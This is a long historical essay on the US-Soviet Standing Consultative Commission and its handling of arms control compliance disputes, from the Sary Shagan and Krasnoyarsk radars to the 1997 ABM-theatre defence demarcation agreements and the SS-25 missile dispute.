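Graybeal and Buchheim thought the SCC could not have done this work in public. In private, Graybeal said, the two sides could discuss an odd-looking activity before outsiders decided it was a violation and the agreements were collapsing. Buchheim told the senators that the word "cheating" came up in the commission and that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language there, but not "out in the street". Alexei Arbatov, a Soviet arms control specialist whom Everard cites, argued that privacy kept technical misunderstandings from becoming political quarrels.

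Privacy also protected intelligence. Graybeal believed that Soviet uncertainty about what American sensors could detect was one of the best deterrents to cheating. He knew of no case where the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising a question.

The arrangement's weakness was that the public could not check the government's answers. Four days before the hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson accused Moscow of lying about its dismantling of old launchers. The government could not reply fully without quoting the 1974 procedures, which were still secret at Soviet request. Senator Edmund Muskie observed that people tend to believe a specific charge if they hear only a general denial. Congress could check only a little more. Six committees received any understandings the SCC reached, but they did not see the minutes of the officials who decided which questions to raise.

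Glenn feared that an administration that had worked hard to sell SALT II would not want to find violations of it. Graybeal replied that an unanswered doubt would grow and damage the agreement more. Papers from 1975 partly support both men. Senator Henry Jackson was holding hearings on Soviet compliance, and Ford's talking points included a warning to officials not to give him anything he could use against the Vladivostok accord, the outline for SALT II that Ford and Brezhnev had agreed in November 1974. But the administration had raised four questions in Geneva only two months after that accord.

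A commission can keep its talks private and still publish the results. In February 1978 the United States published a summary of the compliance questions. The Soviets objected in March, but they kept attending, and later that year the commission completed its agreed statement on missile defence tests. Even Graybeal, who wanted discussions to stay private while they were under way, thought the rule on publishing results was worth reconsidering.

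### Delay, and taking Moscow's word

Senator Gordon Humphrey used the control-post silos to argue that the whole process was slow and too trusting. He said that they appeared in 1970, that the United States asked about them in 1973, and that it simply accepted the Soviet position in 1977. Everard answers that American analysts had found the early ones by 1972 but mistaken them for ordinary missile silos, and that the United States asked about the next group within three to six months of detecting it.

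This answers Humphrey better on the first half of his seven years than on the second. The question still took about three and a half years to close. Some of that time was probably unavoidable, because the silos were unfinished and Schlesinger expected their purpose to become clearer as construction continued. The wait also did little harm, since the silos held no missiles. Delay matters more when the other side can finish what it is doing before anyone complains. The Heritage Foundation charged that this had happened with the air-defence radar, which had taken part in more than a dozen tests before the formal American protest.

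The charge that Washington simply took Moscow's word is weak for the silos, because the CIA had reached the same conclusion from its own evidence, but stronger for the Kamchatka radar. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars at existing test ranges. In 1972 the Americans had given the Soviets a list of ranges that omitted Kamchatka, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected it. When a new radar appeared there in 1975, the Soviets said the range had existed all along. The Americans accepted this, partly because the site already had an older radar of the same general kind. In return, the Soviets acknowledged that they had only two such ranges, which at least settled the question their earlier silence had left open.

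Some suspicions never reached the commission in Geneva. In 1975 American satellites picked up intense infrared radiation from the Soviet Union, and the press reported that the Soviets were trying to blind the satellites with lasers. The US government concluded that the source was several large fires along gas pipelines and did not raise the matter. The Heritage Foundation replied that the radiation was at least ten times as intense as that from a missile launch or a natural fire. The government had not published the measurements, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

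## Writing new definitions for missile defence, 1972 to 2002

The SCC could leave the SS-19 to the SALT II delegations, but those delegations did not deal with missile defence. The SCC therefore had to tighten the ABM Treaty's wording when it proved too loose.

Article VI was the treaty's main weak point. Air-defence and missile-defence systems both consist of a radar, a launcher and an interceptor missile, and the negotiators wanted to stop either side from quietly upgrading its air defences into missile defences. The article therefore barred both sides from giving equipment other than missile defences "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and from testing it "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither phrase in technical terms, because the Soviets were wary of anything that might limit their air defences.

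### The radar at Sary Shagan

In April 1972 the American delegation had put forward its own definition of "tested in an ABM mode", which is printed with the treaty's other side texts in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). An interceptor would meet the definition if, for example, it flew against a target with the trajectory of a strategic missile. A radar would meet it by measuring such a target during re-entry, or by taking measurements during a missile defence test at the same test range. The Americans exempted radars used for range safety or to record test data. Like the American definition of a heavy missile, this one did not bind the Soviet Union.

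In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence noticed a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, operating during missile defence tests at the Sary Shagan range in Kazakhstan. A ballistic warhead is smaller and much faster than an aircraft. Engineers who wanted to know whether an air-defence radar could follow a warhead would have to switch the radar on while one was coming in, which they could do at Sary Shagan. But a radar that was only watching for stray aircraft would also be on during a test. Under the American definition, whether the radar was being tested for missile defence depended on its purpose, which satellites could not observe.

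The activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it in early 1975, but either side could have resumed it while "tested in an ABM mode" had no agreed meaning. On 1 November 1978 the commissioners initialled an agreed statement that defined the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) still called the statement's provisions classified, but American officials had described the main ones. A radar met the definition if it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor. Tracking a strategic missile without such a radar was not enough. The two sides also agreed not to test air-defence and missile defence equipment at the same range at the same time.

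The commissioners added details that day in identically worded statements, *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (1978). The rules for radars that only recorded test data depended on their "potential", which is the average power they emit in watts multiplied by the area of the antenna in square metres. A phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically) with a potential above three million could be placed only at an ABM test range. A radar that emitted 30,000 watts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. Phased-array radars within the limit could also be placed where test missiles came down, or anywhere if they did not measure strategic missiles. A missile that merely passed through a radar's field of view did not count as tracked. Both governments began applying the whole package that day.

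The Americans later saw somewhat different uses of air-defence radars at Sary Shagan and complained again. By then the Reagan administration had taken office, and Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that it heavily downplayed the SCC's role throughout its first term. The commission still produced another text, the *Common Understanding* (1985), which both sides applied from 6 June 1985. It barred them from launching an ABM interceptor from a test range, or a strategic missile towards it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared during a test, the range could switch on its air defences, but its government had to explain the incident to the other side within 30 days.

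The 1985 rule was easier to check by satellite than the American definition of 1972. An observer had to work out only whether a radar was on during a launch, not why it was on or what it was doing. The rule slightly restricted innocent use, though the exception for aircraft reduced this restriction.

The new texts did not end the argument. In February 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush reported that the Soviets had "probably" violated the ban on testing in an ABM mode. It relied on the American definition of 1972, and acknowledged that it knew of no violations of the definition both sides had accepted in 1978. The SCC had settled the rule for the future, but could not make Washington drop its old reading of past events. The case was also fairly easy, because neither government had to give up a weapon it wanted. The SA-5 radar was an old design that needed much more testing, and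 visible changes to the rest of the system, before it could help to stop a strategic missile.

### "Other physical principles"

Agreed Statement D, the treaty's clause on lasers and other future defences, left limits on them to be discussed in the SCC and then set by amendment. It did not specify whether a government could develop and test such a system in the meantime.

That became important after March 1983, when Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) included research on lasers and particle beams in space. Article V prohibited both sides from developing, testing or deploying "ABM systems or components" at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Whether this ban stopped SDI depended on whether a laser counted as an "ABM system" under the treaty.

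| Defence using a new principle | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land: develop and test | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed |
| Fixed on land: deploy | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty |
| Mobile, or in space, in the air or at sea: develop and test | Banned | Allowed |
| Mobile, or in space, in the air or at sea: deploy | Banned | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty |

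American governments had held the narrow reading since 1972. In late 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the broad reading was legally correct, though for the time being it kept its own tests within the narrow one. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty's bans covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, because Article II described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" those components. In his view, Agreed Statement D covered anything newer and restricted only its deployment. He and his supporters said the negotiators would not have needed a separate statement about lasers if the treaty already covered them.

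Defenders of the narrow reading answered that Article II defined an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic missiles, and that the word "currently" showed the drafters expected the parts to change. The separate statement was still useful, because the treaty allowed each side some fixed defences on land and somebody might have tried to deploy lasers there. The statement's wording also supports them, since it calls the future devices "ABM systems based on other physical principles", and Article V bans both sides from testing "ABM systems" in space.

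Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, answered Sofaer in a series of speeches in March 1987. He focused on what the Senate had believed it was approving in 1972. The secretary of state's letter presenting the treaty, and testimony from the defence secretary and senior military officials, had described the narrow reading. Senator James Buckley, one of two senators who voted against the treaty, had objected because it would forbid a laser defence in space. Sofaer replied that such explanations bound a president only if the executive had clearly intended them and the Senate had generally understood and relied on them. Nunn argued that the Senate would then have to write every important explanation into its resolution of consent, and that treaties burdened in this way would fail.

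The Senate sided with Nunn. When it approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it attached a condition requiring presidents to follow the interpretation that the president and the Senate shared at the time of approval. Changing that interpretation would require the Senate's consent or a new law.

Opinions differed on how much the narrow reading hindered SDI. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that it kept scientists from running realistic tests and so from building on early breakthroughs. The physicist Ashton Carter, who had studied the planned tests for the administration, concluded that researchers could address all the outstanding technical questions while complying with the narrow reading. The weapon closest to deployment was a rocket in space that would find a missile by its heat and crash into it. Lawyers on both sides of the dispute mostly agreed that this was an interceptor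 missile, and so banned on either reading. Nitze, the only American negotiator of the treaty who backed the broad reading, agreed. The SCC's 1978 statement had helped settle this by treating missiles that could intercept without guidance from an ABM radar as ABM interceptors.

### Why nobody used the clause

The two governments discussed limits on future defences, but mostly outside the SCC. In the Geneva arms talks in spring 1986, according to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, the Soviets proposed definitions for terms relating to space weapons. Their proposal would have allowed research up to the point of building models or mock-ups of weapons or their parts. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of space defences to the laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986)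 reported that George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought SDI could not proceed "at all forcefully" under that limit. The newspaper also inferred that Gorbachev would not have asked for changes if he thought the existing treaty would stop the programme. That inference is weak, because a government may well ask for clearer wording when the other side has just announced a new interpretation of the treaty.

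Under Agreed Statement D, the Reagan administration had little reason to go to the SCC. Talks there could only limit SDI, while the broad reading allowed tests without any talks. The Soviets preferred the narrow reading and did not want to bargain for a ban they thought they already had. The clause also had no clear trigger. It applied once either side had "created" a new kind of system, but both governments still had only research programmes, and neither had to tell the commission when its work went beyond research.

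*National Security Decision Directive 313*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, shows that the American delegation's task at the treaty's 1988 five-yearly review was to settle compliance complaints, above all about the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk. The reviews might otherwise have provided another chance to update the treaty's definitions. A rule that banned all testing of a new system until the SCC had discussed it would have given the side that was ahead in research a reason to ask for a meeting. Agreed Statement D did not clearly ban such testing, so the two sides argued about what they could do without a meeting.

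### Scuds and the shortest strategic missile

The next problem came from shorter-range missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot air-defence missiles had limited ability to stop them. The United States was already working on better theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies in a region. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences themselves, but Article VI prohibited giving them a capability against strategic missiles, and the treaty did not define what separated strategic missiles from shorter-range ones.

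According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1972 agreements covered missiles of very different ranges, which made it hard to tell which defences counted as ABM systems. The land-based missiles had ranges above 5,500 kilometres, but the Soviet submarine missiles included the SS-N-5, which could fly only 1,400. Taken literally, the agreements might treat a defence that could stop a 1,400-kilometre missile as an ABM system. By the 1990s both sides had retired such short-range submarine missiles, while China had the CSS-2, a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. The CSS-2 reached about 5 kilometres per second, whereas a modern strategic missile reached at least 7.

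American officials had long used a rule of thumb known as the Foster Box, after a Pentagon official who testified in 1972. If a test involved a target faster than 2 km/s or an interception above 40 km, they examined it more closely under the 1978 definition. The new defences would far exceed these limits, so the Clinton administration asked the SCC for a clearer line.

### Nearly four years of talks

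The talks opened in November 1993. The United States proposed to treat an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km/s. Russia wanted to lower that threshold to 3 km/s, limit the target's range to 3,500 km and limit the interceptor's speed to 3 km/s. It also wanted to restrict how many theatre defences each side deployed and where. The United States was worried about losing useful defences because of an ability they had only in theory, while Russia feared that such defences might work against its strategic missiles even if they had never been tested that way.

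In 1994 the Americans moved closer to the Russian position, offering to keep land-based interceptors at or below 3 km/s if they could test faster ones at sea up to six times a year. Then Republicans won control of Congress and called for the negotiations to stop. The talks paused in early 1995, and the Americans went back to proposing limits only on the target.

In May 1995 Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that neither side's theatre defences should pose a "realistic threat" to the other's strategic forces. By November the two sides had settled the rules for slower interceptors but still disagreed about faster ones. *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* (Cerniello, 1997) recounts that officials had prepared a signing ceremony in Geneva in October 1996. It fell through at the last minute because Russia would not sign the text on slower interceptors until the text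 on faster ones was ready.

The presidents ended the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997. Russia dropped its demand for a limit on interceptor speed, and the United States accepted a ban on theatre interceptors in space. The SCC finished the last text on 21 August, and the parties signed the package in New York on 26 September.

### One system on each side of 3 km/s

The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones. The treaty already limited defences against strategic missiles, and both statements exclude those defences.

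| | Slower interceptors | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor's speed in tests | At most 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Target's speed in tests | At most 5 km/s | At most 5 km/s |
| Target's range in tests | At most 3,500 km | At most 3,500 km |
| Interceptors in space | Not covered, because the parties treat them all as faster | Banned, along with substitutes such as lasers |
| Result of keeping to the test limits | The system complies with Article VI | Each government still judges whether it complies |

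The Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American land-based system, had an interceptor that reportedly reached about 2.8 km/s. As long as the army tested THAAD only against targets within the limits, it automatically complied, and nobody had to apply the 1978 definition or estimate what it might do against a strategic missile. If the army had used a target that flew at 5.2 km/s, THAAD would no longer have complied automatically and would have been judged under the 1978 definition.

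The Navy Theater Wide system was to have an interceptor that reached just under 4.5 km/s. Its tests had to stay within the same limits on targets, but meeting those limits did not establish that the system complied with the treaty. The United States still had to decide, under the treaty and the 1978 definition, whether it had given the interceptor a forbidden capability. It conducted an internal review and declared that the system complied. Russia could ask questions in the SCC, but the text gave it no vote on the decision.

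According to the Congressional Research Service, the 3 km/s figure only determines which of the two statements applies. Many people mistook it for a speed limit. The drafters tried to stop the parties from avoiding the rules by renaming weapons. If a party tested a missile against a ballistic target even once, that missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches.

The parties would exchange information each year about their theatre defences, including the interceptors' size and highest demonstrated speed, instead of accepting the limits Russia had wanted. Each would also declare whether it planned certain activities, such as developing land-based or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5 km/s. In September 1997 they all declared that they had no such plans. A party could change its declaration at any time, but the others could then ask for consultations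 in the commission.

### What each side could decide for itself

The parties agreed that theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic forces, and that their scale must match the theatre missiles a country faced. They did not say how many interceptors would be too many, and left that question, the hardest one, to each government. The Clinton administration insisted that Russia had no veto over faster systems. Some Russian observers thought both governments had to agree that such a system was acceptable before the United States deployed it.

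Some American arms control specialists thought the new texts allowed too much. A defence that works against a 5 km/s target might also work against a 7 km/s one. In a head-on approach, a 4.5 km/s interceptor would meet the slower target at a combined 9.5 km/s and the faster one at 11.5 km/s, about a fifth more, which makes interception harder but perhaps not impossible. The critics also pointed out that the treaty prohibited giving even one interceptor the ability to counter even one strategic missile, whereas a "realistic threat" seemed to mean a defence large enough to weaken the other side's whole force.

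Opponents on the other side feared that American officials would weaken their systems to avoid arguments with Moscow. That fear had some basis for the Navy system, whose planned speed was just below the 4.5 km/s figure in the declarations. But the administration said all six of its main theatre programmes could go ahead as planned, and five were under the 3 km/s threshold.

The two presidents said at Helsinki that this technology was at an early stage and would require continued consultations (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). In the statement on faster interceptors, the parties therefore commit to discussing their concerns in the SCC as the technology develops. This was sensible for systems that did not exist yet, but it meant that the next disagreement would go through the same procedure, which had just taken nearly four years.

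### Five parties and one package

The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* reproduces a memorandum on which states had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. The new agreed statements would enter into force only when the memorandum did, which required all five signatories to ratify or approve it.

Russia had practical reasons for wanting the memorandum. The treaty required countries to build new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory and banned them from transferring missile defence equipment to other states. But the Soviet Union had left radars in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and a test range in Kazakhstan. The memorandum made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joint successors, treated their combined area as one territory, and allowed them a single missile defence site between them.

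Clinton's officials at first argued that the memorandum did not need the Senate's consent, because it preserved the original limits and because presidents normally decided which states had succeeded to a treaty. Many members of Congress replied that it gave rights and duties to states that had not had them before. Some also worried that three more parties would make the treaty harder to amend. John Holum, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, testified that the three states had not complicated the SCC's talks.

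In 1994 Congress passed a law under which no agreement that substantially changed the treaty would bind the United States without the Senate's consent. A later law withheld money from the SCC until the president had explained in writing whether the memorandum was such a change. In 1997 the Senate would approve changes to a separate treaty, on conventional forces in Europe, only if Clinton promised to submit the memorandum. He lacked the votes to remove the condition, so he accepted it. He also agreed to submit the statements on theatre defences.

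Clinton then decided to wait until the Russian parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on deeper cuts in nuclear weapons, which it did in April 2000. By then his administration wanted more than a line between theatre and strategic defences. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* lists American papers from January 2000 for a new protocol on national missile defence. In June Clinton and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the value of consultations under the ABM Treaty, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (2000), but they did not agree on the protocol. Clinton left office without sending the 1997 package to the Senate.

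His successor, George W. Bush, wanted defences against missiles that Iraq or North Korea might build. The National Security Archive quotes his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, complaining that using anything not "ground-based" in an ABM mode violated the treaty. In December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

### A technical success or a lost cause?

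In a sympathetic account of the 1997 texts, the SCC did its part and politicians wasted the result. Good evidence supports this view for slower interceptors. The commission used three numbers from a weapon's tests to replace an argument about what the weapon might be able to do. It also finished this work years before the weapons were ready, since the army did not plan to field THAAD until 2006. Congress did not object to the numbers for the target, and its defence legislation for 1996 had defined a test against a strategic missile by the same speed of 5 km/s and range of 3,500 kilometres.

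The account is less convincing for faster interceptors, where the two presidents had to break the deadlock. They did so partly by letting each government decide for itself when a fast interceptor became a strategic defence. The SCC turned their bargain into a usable text with annual reports and a duty to consult, but without an agreed definition.

Others thought nothing the SCC wrote could save the treaty. Thirteen Republican senators told Clinton in 1995 that a "Cold War-era treaty" should not be the cornerstone of American security. They objected to the ban on defending the whole country, which no definition of a theatre missile could lift. By 2000 even the Clinton administration, which supported the treaty, wanted to amend that ban. This suggests that the 1997 statements would not have kept the United States in the treaty for long.

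This view is more persuasive for 2001 than for 1993. When the talks began, the American government still wanted the treaty and was mainly worried about theatre defences, which an agreed statement could have covered. During the delay, opponents of the treaty took control of Congress, and tying the statements to the question of which states had succeeded the Soviet Union gave them another reason to resist. An earlier agreement on slower interceptors alone might well have got through Congress and given the parties several years of clear rules. It would still have lapsed in June 2002, four years before THAAD was due to enter service.

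## Disputes that only leaders could settle: the 1980s

While the SCC was drafting its 1985 rule on air-defence radars, it was hearing two American complaints it could not resolve. One concerned the SS-25, a new Soviet long-range missile, and the other a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union kept the missile, but in 1989, six years after the first complaint about the radar, it agreed to dismantle the radar, largely because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted progress on nuclear disarmament.

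### The SS-25 and the five per cent rule

SALT II never entered into force, but in the early 1980s each government said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the other held to it. The text, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. A missile was a new type if it differed from all those tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or kind of fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight meant the combined weight of the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and decoys or other aids for getting past defences.

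Moscow declared the ten-warhead SS-24, first tested in October 1982, its one new type. Four months after that test, it tested the SS-25, a mobile missile with a single warhead. The Americans called the SS-25 a second new type, while the Soviets said it was a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The dispute centred on throw-weight. The US arms control agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 per cent above the SS-13's, according to the press article *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, but Everard gives the American estimate as about 90 per cent.

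Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had wrongly left the SS-13's guidance device and its aids for penetrating defences out of their count, and had wrongly included a package of test instruments that the SS-25 would not carry in service.

An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the Americans estimated the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150. For the SS-25 to be within 5 per cent of the SS-13, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have to be at least 143, or 43 more than estimated. If 20 of the SS-25's 150 units were test instruments, the SS-13 would need only 124. If the SS-25's true throw-weight was 190, the SS-13 would need 181, which is much harder to believe.

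Only the Soviets knew the real weights, and they did not supply them. SALT II asked the parties to provide information about compliance only "on a voluntary basis", and the database they were to maintain in the SCC covered numbers of weapons, not weights. The treaty specified how to set a baseline for the one new type of missile each side could build. Later missiles of that type would be compared with its measurements at the 25th test launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. The treaty set no such procedure for missiles as old as the SS-13, although any claim of modernisation depended on comparison with an older missile.

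The Americans had to estimate throw-weight from telemetry, much of which the Soviets encrypted. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. The Soviets asked which channels the Americans needed to read, but the Americans refused to say because that would have revealed how they measured Soviet missiles.

The United States also had a fallback charge. If a missile of a type tested by May 1979 carried a single warhead and a device to aim it, the warhead had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that its owner could not easily add more warheads. The Americans estimated the SS-25's share at about 45 per cent, so its warhead was too light if the missile really was an SS-13, as the Soviets claimed. Gloria Duffy, whose analysis Everard follows, doubted that the shortfall mattered much. A second warhead would leave only 10 to 15 per cent of the throw-weight for the equipment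 to aim both, and she thought the Soviets were unlikely to have anything that light.

The SCC discussed the missile but made no progress. By Duffy's account, the Americans apparently just accused the Soviets of a violation and told them to end the programme, while the Soviets provided none of the weights that might have helped their case. A Stanford research group thought there was a small chance that the SS-25 was within the 5 per cent limit. It concluded that a literal reading of the treaty favoured Moscow and a common-sense reading favoured Washington. Shultz, the secretary of state, came close to admitting this on television. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, still called the missile an "unquestionable violation" when he confirmed its deployment in October 1985. According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report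 to the Congress*, the American government still listed it as a violation in a 1993 report to Congress.

The two sides also disputed an older missile, the SS-16, which SALT II banned by name. In September 1982 the Americans told the SCC that the Soviets had secretly deployed it at Plesetsk, a test range in northern Russia. The Soviets denied this and also claimed, wrongly, that no clause of SALT II covered the missile. The session ended in deadlock. But in late 1985 American intelligence saw the Soviets loading equipment for mobile missiles onto trains at Plesetsk, and many analysts concluded that any SS-16s there were going into storage. To apply a ban on a named missile, the two sides had only to establish whether it was there. The 5 per cent rule was more precise, but the Americans could not apply it without Soviet data.

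### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect an incoming attack, but it cannot track warheads over the country behind it and guide interceptors to them. The rule also gave the other side time to react, because large radars take years to build and satellites would spot illegal ones long before a nationwide defence was ready. An agreed statement exempted radars for tracking objects in space from the limits on large phased arrays, but it included no test for telling them apart from early-warning radars.

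American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar in satellite photographs in July 1983. It was about 750 kilometres from the Mongolian border, the nearest one, and faced north-east across some 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. Cost was the most likely reason for choosing this site. According to Boris Surikov, a former Soviet air force general, planners had first chosen Norilsk in the far north, where building on permafrost would have cost about a billion roubles. A site further south cut this to about 350 million.

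The CIA came to a similar conclusion in a secret report of June 1986. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the report found that the radar closed a gap in early warning and that the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. The administration's public findings were more alarming, listing the radar among activities suggesting that Moscow "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory".

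The Americans raised the radar in the SCC that September. The exchange was private, but *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) described it from a leaked classified report. Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviets to stop building until the two sides had resolved the matter. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless". He said the radar would track manned spacecraft launched from two Soviet ranges and help check that both countries kept their commitments in space.

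Ellis replied that the radar closely resembled others that the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars, and that it filled an obvious gap between them. It was in the wrong place to watch Soviet spacecraft enter orbit or land. The Soviets did not change their explanation, but at least one official in Moscow knew it was false. Katayev (1986), a note by a Communist Party official who worked on defence, acknowledged that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward.

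### Thule, Fylingdales and a guided tour

The Soviets countered with complaints about new American radars in Texas and Georgia. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* judged this a weak argument because both radars were on the edge of the country, as the treaty required. The Soviets had a stronger complaint about Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which was on the edge of American territory. The United States had operated early-warning radars with moving antennas at both sites since before the treaty, and in the 1980s it began replacing them with large phased arrays.

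The Reagan administration said it was only modernising radars that the treaty already permitted. That was harder to argue for Fylingdales, where the new radar was on a different site and the old one would keep running alongside it for at least a year. An American general had warned a Senate committee around 1980 of "potential ABM Treaty conflicts" if the United States chose phased arrays. Podvig and Woolf find some technical merit in the Soviet complaint. The Soviets repeatedly offered to mothball Krasnoyarsk if the Americans did the same at Thule and Fylingdales, but Washington refused.

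Some American critics thought the two governments could settle the dispute. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, saw the radar as an isolated case with several possible solutions. But the dispute was politically useful to the administration, because a Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty helped Reagan answer opponents who said his missile defence programme was incompatible with the treaty.

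In September 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, got permission to take three members of Congress to the site, along with American experts and journalists. The visitors took more than a thousand photographs. They found ordinary windows and mortared blocks with no protection against blast or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The radar would therefore have been a poor choice for directing a missile defence in wartime, which was the most alarming American theory of its purpose. The visitors also doubted that it would be much use for tracking satellites, the official Soviet explanation, and confirmed that its location and direction conflicted with the treaty.

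### The price of a new treaty

On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop work on the Krasnoyarsk radar for a year. Shultz answered that only dismantling it would do. A month later six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, set out their options in a memo, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (1987). They still wanted to trade Krasnoyarsk for Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries agreed to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. They advised leaving the other American accusations out of the coming summit, since the two sides could discuss those in the SCC.

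In July 1988, Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control expert, publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States adhered to the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. He still denied that the radar was a violation.

Meanwhile, the Americans were debating whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which would have given them a legal right to suspend the treaty. Twenty senators wanted Reagan to do so. A paper attached to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* set out the case against a declaration. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and a declaration with no action behind it might look weak. Reagan's advisers disagreed about the declaration, but both options in the paper included telling the Soviets that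 there would be no START treaty until they corrected the violation.

In August 1988 Karpov, a former deputy commissioner in the SCC, represented Moscow at the ABM Treaty's five-yearly review. According to messages collected in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he conceded over lunch with William Burns, the head of the American delegation, that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to fit baffles that would restrict its beam to space tracking, and to let the Americans inspect them. A few days later he suggested that the two countries run the radar together. Burns rejected both ideas because leaving the radar standing would not restore the warning time that the siting rule was meant to give the Americans. The review ended without agreement.

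Gorbachev gave way in September 1989, in a letter to President George H. W. Bush. The next month, Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar had been "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo.

### What the commission contributed

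Podvig and Woolf credit the SCC with starting the discussion and helping both governments understand exactly what the complaint was, which they never managed in the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. The commission also put the Soviet explanation on record in enough detail for the Americans to test it. According to a 2002 interview with Viktor Koltunov, who had represented Moscow on the commission, the Soviet delegates admitted there at some point that the radar would be poorly suited to tracking objects in space. This account rests on one participant's memory, but if he was right, the admission badly weakened the Soviet case, which depended on the exemption for space tracking. The commission should not get too much credit for the agreed facts, because anyone with a good satellite could see where the radar was and which way it faced.

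The SCC could not stop construction, which continued for four years after Ellis asked for a pause and ended only when Gorbachev ordered it to. Only the two leaderships could link the radar to START and decide what a new treaty was worth to them. The settlement removed the radar, but the parties still had no agreed test for telling a space-tracking radar from an early-warning one.

### Useless or neglected?

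The Reagan administration doubted the SCC's value from the start. In 1981 it delayed the spring session by about two months while officials argued over whether to keep using the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, later called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and added, "The problem is violations." *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the Los Angeles Times article that quoted him, reported considerable support within the administration for scrapping the commission.

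A presidential advisory committee had made a similar complaint in 1983, when it called reliance on secret diplomacy largely ineffective. Nine of its twelve members were on the board of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that had campaigned against SALT II. The committee also revived the charge about the SS-19, which the two governments had settled in the SALT II talks.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons. *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which he issued in early 1987, gives Soviet violations as the main reason. The Soviets asked for a special session of the SCC, which met in July 1986. There the Americans promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. They also proposed a new arrangement of mutual restraint, which the Soviets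 rejected. On 28 November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

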